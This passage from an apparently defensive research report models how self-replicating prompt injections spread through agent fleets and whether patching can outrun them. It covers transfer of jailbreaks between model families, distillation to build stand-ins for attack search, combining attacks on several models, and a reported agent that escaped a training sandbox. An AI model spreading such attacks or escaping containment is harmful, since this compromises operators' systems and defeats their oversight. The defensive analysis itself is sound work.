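Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. They chose those attacks for that reason, so the number doesn't show how often attacks transfer.

ε therefore depends on where the attacker searched. An attack developed against a cheap, weak model may stay within its family, while one developed against a strong model can probably spread through most of a mixed fleet. The second kind costs more to find. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search took $1.71 in model calls for GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but even the higher price would deter few attackers.

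*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) similarly found that, among 22 agents in an earlier competition, models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. An operator with two Claude models and two GPT models may therefore have a mix closer to two distinct models than four. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The researchers warned that different AI systems could fail together.

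One attack in that competition worked on 45–58% of the tasks with three Gemini models and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta. Dividing 33% by 45–58% gives an ε of about 0.6 to 0.7. But the researchers presented this attack as an example of a widely effective one, so it is not typical.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) helps explain why an attack on one model can work on another. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it was strong against the original model and if the two models represented text internally in similar ways. The researchers also made transfer more likely through distillation, training one model on another's answers. They used only answers to harmless requests, so filtering out dangerous answers would not have prevented the increase.

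Models from different companies may share more weaknesses than one would expect, especially if one was trained on the other's output or both were trained on much of the same text. An operator choosing a second model should ask how its developer trained it. An attacker can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's output, to build a private stand-in for a model and search for attacks on the stand-in.

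Unsafe strategies also seem to spread between model families. In the handover experiments by Wu and colleagues, a modified Qwen model had started the unsafe work. Dividing the DeepSeek and GLM adoption rates by Qwen's 95% gives an ε between about 0.4 and 0.9. The estimate is rough because the Qwen recipient was the same modified model, which also obeyed most direct malicious requests. It may have been generally compliant rather than especially receptive to its own work.

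The table applies these figures to four equally common families and an R0 of 3. The first two rows assume that an attack always works on the model it was developed against. If it works less often, ε is higher.

| Evidence | Rough ε | R with four families |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that beat the most robust models, Dziemian and colleagues | 0.44–0.81 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Attacks from weak models tried on stronger ones, Dziemian and colleagues | Close to 0 | About 0.75 |
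| One widely effective attack, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 0.57–0.73 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Unsafe work started by Qwen, Wu and colleagues | 0.42–0.89 | 1.7–2.8 |

Some of these estimates may be too high. Competitors could adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on another, which makes attacks look more transferable than they are. Many early attacks by OpenAI's GPT-Red failed on other models. A self-replicating prompt also has to make the new model copy it, and the competitions did not test that.

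But in a mixed fleet, an attack that can't cross between model families will usually cause only a small outbreak, so the large outbreaks that defenders need to worry about will tend to come from attacks with an above-average ε.

An attacker can also raise ε on purpose. Geer and colleagues noted that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws, and a message to agents could similarly combine attacks on several models. Finding a separate attack for each of the four models in *Share-Borne AI Virus* cost about $323 in model calls, only $124 more than finding one for Luna alone. A combined message would be longer and perhaps easier to detect, and the attacks might interfere with each other.

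*Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model in every run, so it didn't measure ε. Repeating the 30-agent runs with two models in each group, and an attack tuned to only one of them, would measure ε directly.

### What diversity costs

Mixing models can make a fleet less safe if the added models are less resistant to attack. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Capability only weakly predicted resistance, so an operator can't assume that a capable second model will be safe.

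Wu and colleagues calculate R for unequal models from a table showing how many agents in each family a compromised agent goes on to compromise, depending on its own family. R is the factor by which the outbreak grows per generation once each family's share of the cases settles. If the attack works on every model, and each model copies and adopts it at its own steady rate, R is the average of the models' separate R0s, weighted by how common each model is.

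For example, a clean agent that read one new file from a compromised agent became compromised about 30% of the time with Luna and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If clean agents read each compromised agent's files twice in total, R is 0.6 in an all-Luna fleet and the outbreak dies out. Replacing half the Luna agents with DeepSeek raises R to 1.1, so the outbreak can grow. This assumes that a single attack works as well on each model as the attack tuned for that model did.

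Using more model families also gives an attacker more chances to compromise part of the fleet. Suppose each model has a 5% chance per month of falling to an attack that compromises every agent running it. With one model, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 5%. With four independent models, each running a quarter of the fleet, and no attack able to spread from one model to another, the chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet is 19%, but the chance of losing all of it is one in 160,000. The average loss is 5% of the fleet either way. If the models shared weaknesses, a total loss would be much more likely than one in 160,000.

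The better choice therefore depends on how harm grows with the number of compromised agents. If it grows in proportion, neither choice does better on average. If a hundred compromised agents do more than a hundred times as much harm as one, it makes sense to use several models and accept more frequent small incidents in return for fewer disasters. If any single agent can read the company's passwords, one compromised agent may be a disaster, and using several models makes that more likely. The operator should limit that access before adding more models.

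Repair also takes more work with several models. A filter that reads text can protect every model family, but a classifier that monitors a model's internal activity has to be built separately for each one. If one team builds four classifiers in a row, at the 1.5 to 2.7 hours Anthropic needed for one, the last will be ready 4.5 to 8 hours after the first. The operator must also test each fix on the model it was made for, and may have to wait for several companies to release their fixes.

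The last family to get a fix can keep the outbreak going. With four equally common families, an attack that has an R0 of 5 in a monoculture still has an R of 1.25 within one unpatched family, even if the other three are immune. Agents in that family would also keep writing the attack into shared files, where it could reach any agent whose fix blocks most but not all attempts.

Different models may still run on the same software. All four models in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran on OpenClaw with the same kind of memory file, and in the *ClawWorm* experiments, the attack through add-ons worked against all four models tested. An operator who runs models from four companies on one agent program still has a monoculture in that program.

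### What a single model offers

With one hosted model, a single change can protect the whole fleet. The operator's staff also need to learn only one model's weaknesses, which is the advantage Schneier described for expert administrators.

Identical agents can also give each other more useful warnings. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed having many copies of a program watch for attacks together and alert the rest when one copy detects an attack. A decoy agent could raise such alerts in an AI fleet. If it runs the same model as the other agents, an attack that compromises it probably threatens them all. A mixed fleet would need decoys for every model family. The agents' software would have to send and check these alerts outside the model, because an alert that agents read as text could itself carry an attack.

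Using a mix of models slows both the spread of a compromise and the patching. According to the formula for gradual rollout, a mix helps during the rollout only if it lengthens the outbreak's doubling time by a larger factor than it lengthens the rollout.

With an R0 of 3, four families and the 44–81% transfer rates, the doubling time is 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as in a monoculture. If dealing with four providers makes the rollout three times as long, a monoculture would do better during the rollout. The mix would do better if one filter covers all four families and reaches them just as quickly. A mix also gives defenders more time before the rollout begins, which could matter more if they are slow to notice the attack.

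### Three ways to use more than one model

| Policy | Effect on spread | Effect on repair | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mix | Slows it from the start, and stops it if ε is low enough | Each family may need its own fix | An attack that works on most of the families |
| Spare model | None until the switch | Quick, if staff have tested the spare | An attack that also works on the spare |
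| Different models for workers and checkers | Slows or stops it from the start | Staff can update the checker without changing the workers | A message that gets past both |

**A permanent mix** works best when agents mostly exchange messages with other families. If w is the share of an agent's contacts that run its own model, and the families are otherwise alike, then:

R = R0 × (w + (1 − w)ε)

Suppose R0 is 3 and ε is 0.3. If each department buys its own model and 90% of messages stay within a department, R is 2.8, almost as high as in a monoculture. If the company has two models and arranges the work so that every message goes from one to the other, R is 0.9. Two model families arranged this way can therefore lower R more than ten mixed at random. This arrangement is practical when work passes through fixed stages, such as drafting and editing, but much harder in an office where anyone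 can write to anyone.

**A spare model** leaves every agent running the same model until the operator switches. If the attack is a fraction ε as contagious among agents running the spare, R falls from R0 to about R0 × ε once every agent has switched. As with any rotation, the operator still has to clean the agents' memories.

The operator can test the spare model against the actual attack before switching to it. In a sealed environment, staff can expose the spare model to copies of the messages and memories that compromised other agents. If the attack works in 3 of 30 independent trials, its true success rate is probably below 24%. An operator who uses a permanent mix of models can't run this test beforehand, because they have to choose the models before knowing what the attack will be.

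Since attacks on weaker models rarely work on stronger ones, the spare should be at least as resistant as the everyday model. An operator who can afford to run the stronger model all the time should normally do so. The spare is most useful when the stronger model is too expensive for daily work but affordable for a week. Its provider also needs enough capacity to take on the whole fleet at short notice, when other customers may want to switch on the same day.

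**Using different models for workers and checkers** avoids much of the risk that adding models gives attackers more ways in. When a fleet permanently mixes models, an attacker who can beat any one of them gets into the fleet. If one model does the work and another approves its messages, an attack has to get past both. If each model had an independent 5% chance of failing against a particular attack, at least one model in a two-family mix would fail 9.75% of the time, but a worker and checker would both fail only 0.25% of the time.

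The failures won't be fully independent. If every message between agents goes through the checker, R is R0 multiplied by the share of malicious messages the checker misses. If R0 is 3, the checker has to miss fewer than one in three to end the outbreak. If it missed 44–81% of them, the rate at which attacks on robust models transferred, R would be between 1.3 and 2.4 and the outbreak would continue.

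A checker should do better than that, because it only has to recognise an attack and doesn't need tools or a memory of its own. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a ready-made classifier that screened text before the agent saved it, looking for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every compromised memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The researchers had not tuned the attack to evade the classifier, so a determined attacker would probably get past it more often.

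Repair is simpler because the operator can protect every worker at once by adding a new rule to the checker. But the checker must cover every route between agents. If a fifth of transmissions go through shared files that it never reads, even a perfect checker only reduces R to a fifth of R0. If R0 is more than 5, R is then above one and the compromise keeps spreading. Checking every message also costs money and delays ordinary work.

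For most companies, one resistant worker model with a checker from another family is probably a better starting point than a permanent mix of models. A company that also wants a spare worker model should choose it from a third family, because if the workers switched to the checker's model during an emergency, a single weakness could let an attack past both the workers and the checker.

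## Judging whether patching can win: three worked cases

Once operators have chosen their models, they can estimate in five steps whether a patch would arrive in time and whether it would end an outbreak.

1. Choose the largest share of agents, f, whose compromise would be tolerable. Multiplying it by the number of agents, N, gives the limit.
2. Estimate the doubling time, T.
3. Add up the response delay: the time staff need to notice the attack, decide what to do, build and test a fix, and get it to the first agents.
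4. Compare that total with the permitted delay, T × log₂(fN/m), where m is the number of agents compromised at the start. Leave some time for growth during the rollout.
5. Check that the fix brings R below one, using R = R0 × [u + (1 − u)(1 − e)]. Here u is the share of agents that never get the fix, and e is the share of otherwise successful attempts it blocks.

The R test has to cover all the agents together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an illustrative example in which two groups each have an R below one, but messages between them raise the overall R to 1.09. Isolating agents and limiting what persists in memory lower it to 0.38.

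The table applies the steps to three invented fleets.

| Input or result | Shared workspace | Hosted email assistants | Self-hosted forum agents | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Limit (1%) | 20 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Chosen by the operator |
| Compromised at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Doubling time | 10 minutes | 1 day | 4 hours | Assumed |
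| Compromised when staff notice | 4 | 1,000 | 100 | Assumed |
| Time from noticing to first agents patched | 1.5–2.7 hours | 3 days | 8.7 hours | Anthropic measured 1.5–2.7 hours for building and evaluation; the 3 days are assumed; the forum figure adds OpenClaw's documented six-hour wait |
| R0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
| Attempts the fix blocks | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% | Measured on chatbots, assumed for agents |
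| Agents that never update | 0% | 0% | 30% | Assumed |
| **Permitted delay** | 43 minutes | 16.6 days | 40 hours | Calculated |
| **R after the fix** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.72 | Calculated |

### 2,000 agents in a shared workspace

If a monitor raises the alarm when four of the firm's agents are compromised, 20 of the 43 minutes have already passed. A new classifier would be ready 110 minutes into the outbreak at the earliest, by which time about half the fleet would be compromised.

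Stopping the agents by hand would probably take too long as well. OpenAI's new rules allow an hour between a severe alert and a pause. In this workspace, about 230 agents would be compromised within that hour. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent ran for 2.5 hours after escaping a training sandbox. In 2.5 hours, an outbreak in this workspace would compromise about 94% of the fleet.

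Software can respond much faster. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against a set of rules. In tests, it took 7–12 seconds to recognise an incident, 10–26 seconds to contain it and repair the damage, and 36–94 seconds to write a rule to prevent a repeat. All of this would fit easily into the remaining 23 minutes.

But the tests covered one agent at a time, and the researchers had written the detection rules for known kinds of incident. Rules written by GPT-5 caught 85–96% of incidents, but those incidents were also of known kinds. A new self-replicating prompt might not match any rule. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer in the two settings where the researchers measured this.

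The firm therefore needs an automatic halt or a filter that is already running. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends building ways to block or terminate agents quickly and deciding in advance which situations should trigger an automatic response. The guidance concerns agents that misbehave without an attacker's instructions, but the same controls would work against a prompt injection.

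Raising the limit from 1% to 10% would extend the permitted delay only to 76 minutes, which is too short for a new classifier or for OpenAI's full hour after the alarm. But if the number of compromised agents doubled every two hours, the firm would have 8.6 hours, enough for staff to notice the attack and finish a classifier, which would take 6.7 hours. Patching becomes fast enough at a doubling time of about 70 minutes, assuming that releasing the classifier takes no extra time.

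### 10 million hosted email assistants

If the number of compromised assistants doubles daily, staff notice the attack on day 10 and the provider starts releasing a filter on day 13, when 8,000 assistants are compromised. If the filter reaches half the assistants in 12 hours, roughly the speed of OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback, the number peaks at about 13,000. It then falls because R is 0.32, so patching wins with almost three days to spare.

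| One change | Result | Does patching still win? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice on day 11 | Nearly two days to spare | Yes |
| Staff notice on day 14 | The rollout starts on day 17, after the limit | No |
| Limit of 0.1% | 13.3 days permitted, 13.7 needed | No |
| Doubling every 16 hours | 11.3 days permitted, 10.5 needed | Yes, narrowly |
| Doubling every 5.5 hours | 3.8 days permitted, 5.8 needed | No |
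| R0 of 20 | R is 1.28 after the fix | Only if a further fix or cleaning follows |

The two detection times are realistic. OpenAI's staff took two weeks to notice their agents' first message board and about 11 days to notice the second. In this fleet, that three-day difference would decide whether patching outruns the compromise.

The two faster doubling times come from the published rate for the email worm Morris II, which also makes an R0 of 20 plausible. At that R0, the filter would leave R above one but lengthen the doubling time from one day to about 68 days. The provider would have more than six months before the outbreak reached the limit, which should be long enough to clean the assistants' memories or build a better filter.

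### 100,000 self-hosted agents on a forum

Staff notice this outbreak after about 27 hours and finish a fix by hour 29. OpenClaw's updater can then take 18 hours to install it, so the number of compromised agents passes the limit during the rollout. By the end, about 1,500 agents are compromised and the number is still doubling every 22 hours.

If cleaned agents can be compromised again, the simple model eventually settles with about 18% of the fleet compromised, including nearly half of the agents that never update. Only some of the possible changes would prevent this.

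| One change | R after the fix | Does the compromise persist? |
|---|---|---|
| The patch blocks every attempt | 1.50 | Yes |
| Staff notice the first compromised agent immediately | 1.72 | Yes, but it takes about six days to reach the limit |
| Doubling once a day | 1.72 | Yes, but more slowly |
| 14% of agents never update, instead of 30% | 0.98 | No |
| R0 of 2.5 | 0.86 | No |

Better patches and faster staff can't stop the outbreak in this fleet, because the agents that never update can keep it going among themselves. Either more of those agents have to update, or R0 has to fall. The forum's owner could halve R0 by showing each post to half as many agents.

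The 30% is a plausible figure for software that people run themselves. Xu and colleagues found that in the seven months after one security fix was released, the share of exposed Ollama servers still running an older version fell from 55% to 24%. At 24%, R would still be 1.43. For another flaw, which already had a fix in 2024, the share was 21% in February 2025 and 11% a year later. Patching enough of this fleet could therefore take a year or more, although Ollama servers are not necessarily agents.

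The R0 of 5 may be too low for a forum. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates that if every agent read every post, R would exceed 1 on a forum with more than ten agents, even for the most resistant model it tested. Using an R0 of 5 for 100,000 agents assumes that most of them never see a given post.

The doubling time could be much shorter too. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) found that half the replies there arrived within about five seconds. If the number of compromised agents doubled every 20 minutes, the permitted delay would be 3.3 hours.

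Cleaning agents faster may not be enough either. If operators clean 50% of compromised agents per cycle instead of 5%, the equations in *AgentWorm* still give a steady state with about 36–58% of agents compromised.

### Fleet size, starting points and linear growth

A small fleet has less time because 1% of it is only a few agents. Halving the fleet shortens the permitted delay by one doubling time. A compromise that starts with one agent reaches the workspace's limit of 20 agents after 4.3 doublings and the email provider's limit of 100,000 after 16.6. With 10 million agents and the same ten-minute doubling time, the workspace would have 2.8 hours instead of 43 minutes.

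In a fleet of 200, a 1% limit is two agents, which an attack starting from one agent reaches after one doubling. In a fleet of fewer than 100, one compromised agent exceeds the limit. A small firm should therefore base its limit on how much damage one agent could do, and restrict what each agent can access before an attack starts.

The permitted delay is also shorter if an attack starts from several points. Ten starting points would cut the workspace's delay to ten minutes, and 1,000 would cut the email provider's from 16.6 days to 6.6. If the provider's staff always need ten days to notice an attack, patching would then start too late. But if they notice once 1,000 assistants are compromised, they would notice on the first day and still have 6.6 days to respond.

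Extra starting points may not contribute equally. In 10 of the 12 runs with 30 agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one of the three poisoned files and its descendants accounted for more than half of all compromised agents. The other files mainly raised the chance that at least one chain would spread widely.

Linear growth helps the larger fleets most. Suppose each outbreak stops accelerating when staff notice it and continues at its current rate.

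| Fleet | Time from noticing to the limit, exponential growth | The same, linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | 23 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Hosted email assistants | 6.6 days | 143 days |
| Self-hosted forum agents | 13 hours | 52 hours |

The workspace would still need an automatic response. The forum agents could finish their rollout before reaching the limit, but with R at 1.72 the compromise would keep spreading afterwards.

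### Drills that replace assumptions

An operator can measure the contact rate with a harmless marker. Staff choose 40 agents at random and, for each one, add a different random string, with no instruction attached, to a file or message the agent is about to share. They search the logs to see which other agents read each string and when.

Suppose the 40 strings produce 480 reads in an hour, or 12 per agent. The *Share-Borne* results imply that each read has a roughly 30% chance of compromising an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, so each compromised agent would compromise 3.6 others an hour. The number compromised would double about every 12 minutes, close to the figure assumed for the workspace. With only two reads per agent per hour, it would double every 69 minutes, and a new classifier might arrive just in time.

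The drill needs enough reads to produce a useful estimate. If staff counted only ten reads in total, the true average could be anywhere from half to nearly twice what they measured. They should also record the reads for each agent separately, because a few widely read agents can cause most of the spread.

*MCPHunt* (2026) used a similar method to test whether an agent carries data from one service to another. It planted distinctive values, called canaries, and looked for them where they didn't belong. GPT-5.4 moved them across a boundary in 23.3% of runs in the risky setups. That figure includes transfers the task required. A contact drill should count those too, because an attack can travel in a file an agent was supposed to share.

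A second drill measures the response delay. Staff plant another harmless marker, treat it as an attack, and use a filter rule that blocks only that marker as the fix. An observer records when:

- someone notices the marker
- someone decides to act
- the tested fix is ready
- the first agent receives it
- half the agents have it
- the rollout stops reaching new agents

The last two times help distinguish slow agents from those that never update. If half the agents have the fix after six hours, a steady rollout would leave about 6% without it after 24. If 30% still lack it then, many of them probably can't or won't update, and the operator should include them in u. Wu and colleagues also recommend measuring false alarms and the effect on legitimate collaboration, so that a fast response doesn't look better than it is.

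NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* examined how companies would share information and respond to an AI security incident. Talking through an incident can show that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't measure how long a rollout takes. In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks how long a team would need to replace every credential, and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper".

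At least one timed exercise should start unannounced on a weekend, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. The operator should base the assessment on the slowest result, because an attacker can choose when to start.
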